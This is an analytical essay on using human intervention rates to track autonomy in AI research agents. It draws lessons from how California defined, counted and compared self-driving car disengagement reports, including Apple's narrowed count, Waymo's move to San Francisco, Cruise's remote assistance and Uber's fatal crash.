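# Measuring progress toward autonomous AI research by how often humans intervene

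## What an intervention rate is and why it might track research autonomy

An intervention rate is the number of times people step in to correct, redirect, unblock, stop or replace an AI agent's work, divided by the amount of work the agent does. The companies that build the most advanced AI now delegate much of their coding, experiment running and analysis to agents, and some have begun to publish such figures. A falling rate may mean that the agents are doing more of the research on their own, but it can also fall for reasons that have little to do with the agents.

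In an ordinary session, a researcher might want to know how much a small language model benefits from a filter that removes duplicate documents from its training data. She has already trained the model with the filter, so she asks an agent to run an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what changes. The agent writes the configuration and starts training a copy of the model without the filter. She checks the run after a few minutes, sees that it also uses a different batch size, which would spoil the comparison, and tells the agent to restore the original. The agent restarts the run and later reports that the filter raises the test score by half a point. That figure comes from one run of each version, so she tells the agent to repeat both with three random seeds. The agent returns a table, and she accepts the result.

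An agent, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines it, is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. The session is the whole exchange, from her request to her acceptance. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work within it: Anthropic times a turn from the moment the agent starts until it stops, whether it has finished, has a question or has met an interruption from the user. This session has three turns. An intervention is a human action, after the agent has started a task, that corrects, redirects, unblocks, stops or replaces its work, so her two corrections count and her opening request and final acceptance do not. The unit of work is whatever one divides the interventions by:

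intervention rate = number of interventions / amount of work

A laboratory with thousands of sessions would divide the total number of interventions by the total work. For this one session, the rate is 2 per session, 2 per task, or about 0.67 per turn. If a skilled person would have needed four hours for the ablation, the rate is also 0.5 per human-equivalent hour, a unit that measures a task by how long a person would take, regardless of how long the agent runs. All four figures describe the same session, so a rate quoted without its unit is close to meaningless.

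### Capability, reliability and latitude

The intervention rate combines the effects of an agent's capability, its reliability, and the latitude people give it. Capability is what the agent can do at all, and reliability is how often it does it. Latitude is how much people let the agent do before they check, and which actions they permit without asking. In the example, the agent held the batch size fixed once told to, so it was evidently capable of doing so, and its first mistake was a lapse of reliability. The researcher caught that mistake early only because she chose to check. If she had given the agent more latitude and read only the final table, she might have corrected the mistake hours later or never.

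Tests of AI systems show how far capability and reliability can diverge. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the "50% time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time humans typically take for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, then a leading model. In the same month, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) noted that the most advanced model reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 1 hour and 10 minutes. The two figures may not describe the same model, and both are now old. Still, a researcher has to watch an agent that fails half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours.

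An agent's latitude depends on how the user oversees it and how the product is designed as much as on the model's behaviour. Anthropic treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by all three. Its main evidence comes from Claude Code, its coding agent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. If capability alone set their length, they would be expected to jump when a new model came out, but they grew smoothly. Anthropic concludes that people were letting the agent do less than it could handle. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring latitude from the orchestration code (the program that connects a model to its tools and sets the checks on it), without watching the agent work.

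People who give an agent more latitude can also intervene more often. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks. A laboratory that counted only interruptions would therefore see its rate rise as its staff came to trust the agent more.

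Some simple arithmetic shows the difficulty. Suppose the agent makes *f* faults per human-equivalent hour, people catch and correct a share *c* of them with one intervention each, and *e* further interventions per hour have nothing to do with faults. Then the rate is

*R* = *f* × *c* + *e*

With *f* = 0.5, *c* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.1, people intervene 0.5 times an hour. The rate drops to 0.3 if a better agent makes half as many faults. It also drops to 0.3 if the agent stays the same and people catch half as many of its faults, but then the laboratory's results contain three times as many uncorrected errors. Capability and reliability affect *f*, and latitude mostly affects *c*, but the published number is *R*, which combines these effects. The contribution from *e* is not negligible either. When Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 human interruptions by reason, 32% supplied missing technical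 context or corrections, but 17% came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 5% because the user had changed the requirements.

### What capability tests leave out

Even a rate this muddled may still be useful, because capability tests measure agents in conditions unlike research. Chan and colleagues note that benchmark tasks have clear objectives while research goals are ambiguous, that the tasks take less time than research does, and that they mostly test an agent working alone, although laboratories use agents together with people. Results also shift with the software around the model, and some test questions may have leaked into training data. A high score can therefore show that automated research is getting nearer, but not how far off it is.

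Tests also become less informative as models improve. Cotra, who works at METR, gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around that 12-hour estimate, because the test had few tasks left that were hard enough to tell the best models apart. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warn that measurement is becoming more difficult. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of the new tasks asked models to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. It is unclear how far gains on checkable tasks carry over to that kind of work, and a test suite made mostly of checkable tasks is poorly suited to measuring this.

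Companies publish figures on real use, but most of them count activity. OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026 and 5.7 by October. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, object that such measures record how much work agents do, have an uncertain relation to research progress, and are reaching their ceiling or soon will. Agents already write over 90% of the code at Anthropic, for example, so that share can rise little further. An intervention rate instead measures how much human help a given amount of agent work still needs. It is not among the fourteen metrics that Chan and colleagues propose. The closest of those are a record of how researchers spend their time and a list of the actions that agents may take without human approval, which measures latitude directly. Chan and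 colleagues also warn that no single metric is enough, and this applies to an intervention rate too.

### OpenAI's intern and its researcher

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including tasks that would take a human expert a few days. The company said it had met this goal "according to our measurements", but it gave no threshold for success and called its measurement efforts preliminary. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

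Both dates come from an October 2025 livestream in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called them "plausible", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. The definition of the researcher is less settled. On the livestream, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki spoke of "a system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Plan*. The September post describes a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, interprets the researcher as a system that, unlike the intern, could set its own questions and run experiments with less human input.

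On any of these readings, much of the difference between the intern and the researcher is how much people still have to do. An intern could meet the definition whether it needs direction at every step or once a week. OpenAI says that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. It also says that its agents still need significant steering, with at least one intervention in over half of the successful tasks in its class of longest tasks. A record of that steering, kept the same way until 2028, would give outsiders something to compare with the second announcement.

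Little information is available at present about how much AI research companies have handed to agents. Pistillo and colleagues, writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, complain that companies disclose it voluntarily, sporadically and each by its own metrics. Anthropic, for instance, reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, meaning it completed most of a task from a broad request while humans supervised. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that this is a different quantity from OpenAI's success rate on delegated tasks. Even better figures would need a risk threshold, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) observes that, for automation metrics in general, nobody has established what value would indicate excessive risk.

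### The argument for the measure

The case for using intervention rates rests on three premises: better agents need less help with the same work, logs show that help, and analysts can compare logs from different periods. If all three are true, a falling rate is evidence of growing autonomy.

Some direct evidence supports the first premise. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the most difficult class of tasks doubled. This fits the premise, although Claude itself classified the sessions and judged their success. The qualifier "with the same work" is essential because Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and users also interrupt it more often on the most complex tasks. A better agent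 that is given harder tasks could therefore need as much help as the one it replaced.

The second premise holds well for some products. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, and it can do this at scale, since a later analysis covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. For agents that customers build themselves, Anthropic sees only single actions and cannot reliably join them into sessions. Even a complete log leaves out help that people give elsewhere. If the researcher in the example had fixed the batch size in her own editor, the agent's log might show one correction instead of two.

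The third premise is the weakest because the conditions under which logs are collected change over time. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and Anthropic suspects that this helped shorten its longest turns. OpenAI's unaided success rates rose between March and October 2026, but The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks also changed, so the rise could reflect stronger models, better choices about what to delegate, or both. A comparison over time has to hold the work constant, and the raw logs provide no way to do that.

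Self-driving cars offer the closest precedent. California required companies testing them on its roads to report disengagements, when control passed from the car to a human driver. For about a decade, observers divided these by the miles driven and used the result to measure progress. In both driving and research, a machine does the work and a person takes over when needed, and the hope is that takeovers become rarer as the machine improves. But driving has a natural unit, the mile. Some miles are harder to drive than others, but an odometer counts them objectively. Research has no comparable unit, since a session may contain one ablation or a week of loosely related requests. An hour of an agent's running time contains more work when the model runs faster. Human-equivalent hours are usually someone's estimate of how long a job would have taken a person, because no person did it.

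## How California defined and counted disengagements

California could use the mile as its unit of work, but it still had to decide which takeovers to count. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits to test self-driving cars on public roads, adopted a definition of disengagement in 2014. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for a 2019 proposal on delivery vehicles, the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had encouraged states in 2013 to collect data on crashes and on occasions when a system prompted its driver to take over. California's definition also covered takeovers that the driver began unprompted.

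### The definition and who had to report

Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) reprinted the original regulation, and its definition survives almost unchanged in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). A disengagement is a deactivation of the autonomous mode in either of two circumstances:

- "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" (a detected failure, for short);
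- "the safe operation of the vehicle requires" the test driver to switch off the autonomous mode and "take immediate manual control" (a safety takeover).

The 2022 text adds that, for cars without a driver, a deactivation counts as a disengagement if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public requires it.

A detected failure counts even if it put nobody at risk. If a sensor drops out for a second on an empty road and the car hands back control, the company should report it. A safety takeover counts if the driver had to act at once, even if the car had no fault.

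Every company with a testing permit had to report disengagements, whether it built its own cars or fitted its technology to someone else's. The rule applied to cars that could do all the driving for a sustained period, at least in some conditions. It excluded driver-assistance systems, which need constant human control or monitoring. It covered only testing, which meant driving by the company's employees, contractors or designees.

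The reporting year ran from December 1 to November 30, and reports were due on January 1. A company's first report covered the period from the day it received its permit to November 30 of the following year. That period could last almost two years, during which the company might not appear in the figures. ITS International (2016) reported that seven of the eleven companies then testing had to file in the first round. Three years later, the California DMV (2019) received 48 reports, when 62 companies held permits.

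### What each entry recorded

For each disengagement, companies filled in one row of the California DMV's *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2020). The form has columns for the date, the vehicle's identification number, and who initiated the disengagement (the car's system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger). Another column is for the type of location: interstate, freeway, highway, rural road, street or parking facility. The company also had to state whether the car could operate without a driver and whether one was present. The last column is for a free-text description of what caused the disengagement, including any role played by weather, road surface, traffic, construction or a collision. Under the regulation, this description must be plain enough for a non-technical person to understand.

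A separate table lists each car's disengagements for the year and its autonomous miles for each month, but does not split the miles by type of road. If a company reported ten disengagements on freeways and ninety on streets, a reader could not tell which type of road had more disengagements per mile, because the company might have driven nine times as far on streets. A laboratory would have the same problem with research agents if it recorded the type of task for each intervention but not how much work the agents did on each type.

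The 2014 version also required companies to report whether the disengagement was the result of a planned test and how long the driver took to assume control after an alert. In 2017 the DMV proposed that companies also report whether each disengagement was safety-related and what type of incident the takeover had prevented. Apple, which had just received its testing permit, asked the DMV to drop the question about prevented incidents, arguing that it "requires speculation about future events that have not occurred". According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018), the agency removed both proposed questions and the older one about planned tests before it adopted the new rules. The 2022 text also omits the driver's response time.

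These deletions made the reports easier to complete but harder to interpret. Apple's argument had some merit, since a company can only estimate what would have happened without the takeover. But a company has to make much the same estimate to decide whether safe operation "required" the takeover. Without the questions, companies still made that judgement but no longer had to report it. A near-collision and a harmless software error each took up one row, and a reader could tell them apart only by the company's description.

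### Hard cases

Suppose a test driver sees cones and a worker with a flag ahead, and takes the wheel well before the car reaches them. The definition could be read to exclude this precautionary takeover, because safe operation did not yet require it, or to include it, because a sensible driver would not wait to find out whether the car could cope. Google dealt with the uncertainty by replaying its 2015 takeovers in simulation. Apple wanted to exclude such cases altogether. In a 2017 letter, which MacRumors' *Apple Asks California DMV to Make Changes to Autonomous Vehicle Testing Policies* (2017) quotes at length, it proposed limiting disengagements to unexpected events in which the driver had to prevent a crash or traffic violation. Takeovers at construction zones would not count if the driver's training called for them, and neither would "discretionary" ones, such as when a driver felt that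 a vehicle was approaching too quickly. But construction zones are where a car is likely to need help, and under this proposal a company could improve its rate by training its drivers to take over at every one.

If the driver reaches the end of a planned test route and switches the system off, the event falls outside the definition because nothing has failed and nothing is urgent. But engineers might also disconnect a sensor on purpose to check that the car detects the failure and returns control. The car has then detected a failure, so on a literal reading the company should report the event. The original question about planned tests makes sense only if the DMV expected companies to report such events. Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* notes that engineers may disengage deliberately to validate their systems, and that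 companies may differ over whether to report nearly identical events. A company that tests its safeguards often and reports every test will look worse than one that never tests them.

Takeovers for comfort are harder to classify. Suppose the car brakes sharply for a plastic bag and the driver takes over to give the passengers a smoother ride. If nobody was in danger and the system detected no fault, neither circumstance in the definition applies. With another car close behind, the same braking could cause a collision. Companies such as Waymo gave "unwanted maneuver" as a cause in their 2017 reports, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. That phrase fits both cases. Engineers also want to learn about comfort from takeovers. *Analysis of autopilot disengagements occurring during autonomous vehicle testing* (2017), a study of the first seven companies' reports, treats disengagements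 as important to ride comfort as well as safety. A company could reasonably log every uncomfortable manoeuvre for its engineers and leave most of them out of its report to the state.

A disengagement can count even when the car has done nothing wrong. For example, another motorist might run a red light, leading the test driver to brake. The event counts if safe operation required the driver to take over immediately, but not if the car was about to brake by itself, which the driver cannot know at the time. Ignoring blame makes sense for a measure of how far a car can drive alone, because a car that cannot safely handle other people's mistakes still needs a driver.

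The DMV's descriptions of the rule did little to settle these questions. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 regulations, which ended disengagement reporting, describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". The regulation's definition is far narrower, and would be redundant if every deactivation counted. In the 2019 rulemaking, California's AAA motoring clubs asked the DMV to make companies' reports more alike by giving them more direction, such as categories for causes. The DMV replied that its form already provided this direction. But the 2020 form offers fixed choices only for who initiated a disengagement and where it happened, and companies describe the cause in free text.

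### Apple's "important" disengagements

Apple's first report, covering April 2017 to November 2018, counted disengagements in two ways. Until June 2018 the company reported every manual takeover and software disengagement. From July it reported only "important disengagements", which it defined as those that might have led to a safety-related event or a violation of the rules of the road. AppleInsider gives the figures from the letter accompanying the report, and Fortune (2021) gives those for the next two years.

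| Period | Autonomous miles | Disengagements reported | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to June 2018 | 24,604 | 76,557 | 0.32 |
| July to November 2018 | 56,135 | 28 | 2,005 |
| 2019 | 7,544 | 64 | 118 |
| 2020 | 18,805 | 130 | 145 |

The distance between reported disengagements grew about 6,200-fold when the count changed, from a starting rate of about three disengagements per mile. Some press coverage obscured this increase by combining the two periods. For example, MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) contrasts the new rate with one disengagement every 1.1 miles "if the full data is counted". That figure includes the miles from both periods but leaves out most of the later disengagements, because the full data for July onwards never appeared.

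Neither of Apple's counts fits the regulation well. Apple called its earlier reporting "over-inclusive", and some of it probably was. Its drivers made 40,198 manual takeovers, which were required whenever they met a situation beyond the system's proven abilities, such as an approaching emergency vehicle or a construction zone. The software initiated the other 36,359 disengagements, for instance when it could not plan a path or track an object, or when messages between its parts failed. Those look like detected failures, which the regulation counts whether or not they were dangerous. They alone amount to one disengagement every 0.68 miles.

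The later count seems too narrow for the same reason, since it would omit a software failure that neither threatened safety nor risked breaking traffic law. The new threshold closely resembles the definition Apple proposed in 2017, which the DMV did not adopt. Apple still counted 28 events. Two were collisions in which other motorists hit its cars, so Apple did not use blame as a reason to leave them out.

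These figures cannot show how much Apple's cars improved in 2018. The cars drove more than twice as far in the last five months as in the previous fifteen, perhaps on different roads and with better software. If the cars and roads had stayed the same, the figures would imply that about one in 6,200 of the old disengagements was "important". Apple could have checked this ratio by counting one month's disengagements under both definitions. A laboratory that changes its definition of an intervention can do the same, but only while it still has the old logs.

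A break like this also distorts comparisons with later years. Apple's 2019 rate of 118 miles per disengagement looks like a hundredfold improvement on the blended 2018 figure of about one disengagement per mile, but a 17-fold decline from the 2,005 miles per disengagement of late 2018. Apple may have widened its count again, driven in harder conditions, or both, and the rates alone are not enough to tell which. Chance could plausibly explain the rise to 145 miles in 2020, which *Fortune* took as a sign of better technology, because the two years had only 64 and 130 disengagements. If disengagements occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about 40% fewer per mile to 10% more.

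### What the data showed about crashes

A disengagement rate would be more useful if it predicted accidents. Between September 2014 and November 2016, 12 companies with 144 cars reported 5,328 disengagements over 1,116,605 autonomous miles, or one every 210 miles. By one count, 42 of those disengagements, less than 1%, led to accidents. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* examined the 2,578 disengagements that nine companies reported for 2016 and found that none resulted in an accident. Both counts can be right only if all 42 accidents happened before the period covered by the 2016 reports. The counts probably differ because they used different methods to link accidents to disengagements. Companies reported collisions on a separate form, so researchers had to match crashes to disengagements themselves.

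In the early data, the number of accidents also correlated strongly with the number of autonomous miles, as would be expected of any cars, because more driving creates more chances for an accident. This correlation does not show that cars from a company with frequent disengagements are more likely to crash.

The early reports were poorly suited to testing that. In 2016, according to IEEE Spectrum, Waymo drove 635,868 miles, over 95% of the total, and reported 124 disengagements. The other eight companies together drove fewer than 33,500 miles but reported 2,454 disengagements, an average of at least one every 14 miles. Pooling the companies combines miles driven mostly by Waymo with disengagements reported mostly by the others. If accidents occur roughly in proportion to miles driven, most will involve Waymo, and frequent disengagements may appear to go with fewer accidents. That pattern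 would result from how testing was divided among the companies, and would be little evidence of how well takeovers warn of accidents.

A more basic problem would remain even with more data, because a successful takeover prevents the accident it might have predicted. If two groups of drivers tested equally faulty cars, the more attentive group would have more disengagements and fewer accidents. Test drivers had so little time to notice a failure and react that they had to be about as alert as people driving ordinary cars. To find out whether disengagements predict accidents, a researcher would need to hold both the reporting threshold and the drivers' attention roughly constant, but the reports give little information about either.

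### What the reports achieved

The reports still gave the public facts it would not otherwise have had. Other states with self-driving tests required no such disclosures, according to *Self-Driving Test Miles Zoom In California* (Bigelow, 2019). California's reports showed who was testing and how much. Total autonomous mileage rose from about 500,000 miles in one reporting year to 2.05 million in the next and 2.88 million the year after that (California DMV, 2020). It exceeded 9 million in the twelve months to November 2025 (California DMV, 2026). Some companies, including Tesla and Subaru, reported driving no autonomous miles in California in the 2018 reporting year.

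The mileage also let outsiders check the rates that companies and journalists quoted. Outsiders can easily split Apple's blended rate into a rate for each period because Apple reported the miles and disengagements for each period, rather than only the rate.

The reported causes of disengagements were useful too, although some companies described them in more detail than others. Apple disclosed in its letter that its system could not yet handle construction zones or unexpected objects in the road, which is more informative about its cars than either of its disengagement rates. When several companies gave vague causes in their 2017 reports, the DMV had eight of them supply more detail and published the additions. This suggests that a regulator can improve such records without changing the definition of a disengagement, if someone reads the entries and asks for more detail.

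Experts disagreed about how useful the rates were. Bigelow quotes Mike Ramsey, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who thought that differences in location, thresholds and accuracy meant nobody could rely on the reports "in any meaningful way". Bigelow considered them the best view outsiders had of individual testing programmes, and useful for following one company from year to year. Waymo reported one disengagement every 5,596 miles in the 2017 reporting year (63 in total) and one every 11,018 miles in 2018 (114 in total), a change too large to be due to chance. It is good evidence of progress if Waymo kept its threshold and driving conditions the same, but Apple's report from the 2018 round shows that a company could change its threshold partway through a single report. The DMV warned in 2019 that the reports "are not intended to compare one company with another".

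## How road choice and incentives distorted the driving figures

Journalists and campaigners compared the companies anyway, and the companies advertised their own rates in good years. The comparisons were often misleading because companies drove on different roads, some drove too little for a stable rate, and the rule excluded some cars and some kinds of human help. Only part of this was deliberate. An auditor can catch a company that hides takeovers, but an honest change in where the cars drive distorts the rate even if every entry is accurate.

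### Waymo's move into San Francisco

Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, had almost four times as many disengagements per mile in 2021 as in 2020, while its business was expanding. In the 2020 reporting year, it drove 628,838 miles in California with 21 disengagements, or one every 29,945 miles. That rate put it first, just ahead of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, according to Crowe (2021) in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*. In 2021, it drove 2.3 million miles with 292 disengagements, or roughly one every 8,000 miles, according to Hawkins in *Fewer robot cars are driving more miles in California*. At the 2020 rate, it would have had about 77 disengagements, so chance cannot explain the change.

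Waymo blamed a new vehicle, the Jaguar I-Pace. IDTechEx, a market research firm, speculated that the cause was San Francisco, with its dense traffic, cyclists and pedestrians. Both changes came at once. Waymo (2022) described introducing its fifth-generation driving system on the Jaguar in San Francisco, where it drove over 2.7 million miles in 2021. That is more than the DMV recorded for Waymo in the whole state, perhaps partly because the DMV's year ended in November, so nearly all of Waymo's California testing that year was probably in the city.

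A change of roads could produce a fall of this size by itself. Suppose a car needs a takeover every 40,000 miles in the suburbs and every 8,000 miles in the city. It would average one takeover every 28,600 miles if 90% of its miles were in the suburbs, but one every 8,700 if 90% were in the city.

The reports do not divide miles by place, so nobody can test this explanation cleanly. A reader could use the vehicle identification numbers to separate the Jaguars from Waymo's older minivans, but if the Jaguars did most of the San Francisco driving, that comparison would mix the effect of the vehicle with the effect of the city. Brad Templeton, an early adviser to Google's car project, similarly argues in 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* that nobody can measure how much harder San Francisco is than Silicon Valley, because the vehicle changed too.

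Waymo reported driving about 17,000 miles per disengagement in 2022, while it was still testing in San Francisco. Part of the 2021 fall was therefore temporary. Early faults in a new vehicle could explain this, but so could software that was getting better at city driving. San Francisco probably contributed to the fall, but the public figures are not enough to determine by how much.

California's figures left out the best evidence of Waymo's progress. By the end of 2021, Waymo had run a commercial service in Arizona for over a year with nobody behind the wheel, and had given tens of thousands of these rides in the past year (Waymo, 2021). None of them appeared in the figures, because companies did not have to report driving in other states (Claycord, 2020). Cars inside California later dropped out of the figures too once they were good enough to work alone, because the DMV's mileage covers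 testing but not commercial deployment. Reported miles fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* attributes this mainly to Waymo's shift from testing to deployment.

Waymo seems to have chosen its roads honestly. It went to San Francisco because it wanted to carry passengers there, and its intervention rate worsened. A company that cared mainly about the rate would have stayed in the suburbs or tested elsewhere. Arizona and Florida became centres for testing partly because they required no disclosure, according to Claims Journal (2020), although good weather and wide roads also attracted companies.

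### Baidu at the top of the 2019 table

Baidu, the Chinese search company, had the lowest disengagement rate in California in 2019. It reported six disengagements in 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. Waymo reported one every 13,219 miles, but it drove 1.45 million miles.

Six disengagements are too few to support that ranking. If disengagements occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for Baidu's rate runs from one every 8,300 miles to one every 49,000. A fleet with Waymo's rate would average about eight disengagements over Baidu's distance, and would have six or fewer about 29% of the time. Three more disengagements would have put Baidu behind Waymo. The more companies the table includes, the more likely it is that the top one ranks first partly by luck, especially if it drove few miles.

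A year earlier, Baidu had reported 88 disengagements in 18,093 miles, or one every 206 miles. Luck does not explain an 88-fold improvement in a year. It could have come from better software, easier roads or, as with Apple's count in 2018, a narrower idea of what to report. No public evidence shows that Baidu manipulated its figures. The people who ranked the companies without looking at how far each had driven made the clearer mistake.

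Campaigners used the last annual reports in much the same way. In 2026 Consumer Watchdog pointed out that Nuro's miles per disengagement had fallen from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and called the technology unproven. Nuro was then preparing a robotaxi service with Uber. Consumer Watchdog may be right, but Waymo's fall in 2021 would have supported the same criticism, and Waymo went on to run a large driverless service in the same city. A reader would need to know where Nuro drove, and with which vehicles, before drawing a conclusion.

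### Cruise's remote assistants

Cruise reported nine disengagements in about 863,000 miles of testing with safety drivers in 2022, or one every 96,000 miles. It had reported none for its driverless cars in their first 6,365 miles, in 2021. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that remote staff were intervening to help Cruise's cars every 2.5 to 5 miles, according to two people familiar with its operations. Cruise replied that its driverless cars started a remote assistance session every four to five miles and spent 2% to 4% of their time in such sessions.

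The reported rate of help sessions was about 20,000 times the rate of disengagements, but the two figures describe different cars in different years, and most of the sessions were probably less serious than a takeover. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, said that cars often requested help before it was clear they needed it, and that many resolved the problem before anyone looked. Other sessions were requests for a quick confirmation, and some required a person to guide the car through a difficult situation. Judging how independent the cars were would have required the number of sessions of each kind.

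Cruise did not have to report remote assistance as disengagements. A disengagement requires someone or something to switch off autonomous mode, but a remote assistant only gives advice while the car continues to drive itself. The California DMV has kept that distinction in its new rules, which require permits for remote drivers but not for remote assistants.

The distortion came from the reporting rule, which the DMV had written for cars with a person in the driver's seat. As companies removed that person, most of the remaining help was of a kind the rule did not cover. The evidence does not show that Cruise moved help to a remote centre to improve its rate. A car with nobody in it has to get help from outside, so the remote sessions would have been useful under any reporting rule. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report about an October 2023 crash, but that admission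 was unrelated to its disengagement count.

### Tesla and driver assistance

Tesla avoided reporting by telling regulators that its "Full Self-Driving" software was a driver-assistance system, which the reporting rule excluded. Tesla had 32 vehicles registered with the DMV for testing in 2021 but submitted no report, according to Hawkins, while 60,000 customers were using the software. If each had used it for ten miles a week, they would have driven about 31 million miles in a year, although not all in California. The companies that reported to the DMV drove about 4 million miles combined. Tesla still logged no autonomous test miles in California in 2025 (Goytia, 2026, *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*).

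Tesla's argument was reasonable because its software needed constant human supervision, but nearly every car in the disengagement reports needed it too, which is why they had safety drivers. Uber had tried the same argument in 2016, when it began testing in San Francisco without a permit. The DMV revoked its cars' registrations, and Uber gave in. According to Templeton on 4brad, the DMV based its decision on the system a company was trying to build, whether or not a person was supervising the prototype. The DMV did not apply that standard to Tesla in the same way.

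This choice was deliberate and had an obvious effect on the statistics, but Tesla probably made it mainly to let its customers keep using the prototype in California, rather than to avoid a bad disengagement rate. Ordinary customers could not test autonomous cars, so a change of classification would probably have stopped them. Templeton guessed from videos and his own driving that Tesla's rate would have been among the worst in the table. He also noted that nobody could tell which of the customers' takeovers were necessary.

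The DMV has since tried to make this harder. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of its new regulations, counts a vehicle as autonomous if it is "designed with the goal" of driving itself, even if it cannot yet do so. The department may use a company's demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage to decide whether a vehicle qualifies. A company that advertises autonomy would find it harder to tell the DMV that it is only building driver assistance, although the department would still have to be willing to dispute that claim.

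### Uber and the danger of discouraging takeovers

Rewarding a low disengagement rate pushes safety drivers to take over too late, which may kill someone. Taking over too early only loses the company a little data. Templeton thinks companies should tell their drivers to "disengage if anything seems at all scary", and worries that a public score could lead companies to take risks to improve it.

Uber's test programme in Arizona shows how this pressure can build. In early 2018 Uber was struggling to meet its internal target of 13 miles per intervention, according to company documents that The New York Times obtained. It had also cut the crew in each car from two people to one, who had to watch the road and label events for the engineers. Days before the fatal crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the programme, warned executives that cars had been damaged nearly every other day in February.

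On March 18, one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her or predicted her path. The system recognised the danger with 1.2 seconds left, then waited one second before acting. Uber had programmed this delay so that false alarms would not make the car brake or swerve violently. It alerted the driver, who had been looking at her phone, 0.2 seconds before the impact.

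The Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and inadequate supervision of its drivers. Its findings don't show that Uber told drivers to let dangerous situations develop, so the crash doesn't prove that a target for interventions killed someone. But two of Uber's decisions would tend to lower a count of interventions without making the car better. Suppressing false alarms removes events that might prompt a takeover, and a driver who works alone for hours will miss some of the faults she should catch. In the formula from the first section, missed faults lower *c*, the share of faults that people catch, and therefore lower the published rate.

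### The companies' objections

By early 2020 the leading companies were publicly criticizing the metric. Vogt, then Cruise's technology chief, wrote in January that the reports were "woefully inadequate for most uses beyond those of the DMV". He called it a myth that you can tell much from disengagements about whether a car is ready for commercial use. When the reports came out in February, Waymo posted that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its system or distinguish it from competitors, according to Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020). Aurora, another developer, also objected.

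The companies also publicized the same numbers when they were flattering. A year earlier, Waymo (2019) had published a chart of its falling disengagement rate, announced a 50% reduction, and written that the reports helped the state understand "how well a self-driving car is doing its job". Cruise called the signal a myth in 2020 but later advertised an average of one reportable disengagement every 28,520 miles in 2021, a figure that The Robot Report quotes from its blog.

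This inconsistency does not make the objections wrong. Waymo's rate had improved in 2019 and Cruise's miles per disengagement had risen by 134%, so neither company was objecting because of a bad year. Waymo had just lost first place to Baidu, which gave it a motive to object but also a good example of the problem with ranking companies. The objections are strongest against comparing companies and against using the rate to decide whether a car is safe enough to deploy. They are weaker against tracking one company over time, which is how Waymo and Cruise used the numbers themselves. Even then, a change of vehicle and city could easily make one company's figures hard to compare across years, as Waymo's next two reports showed.

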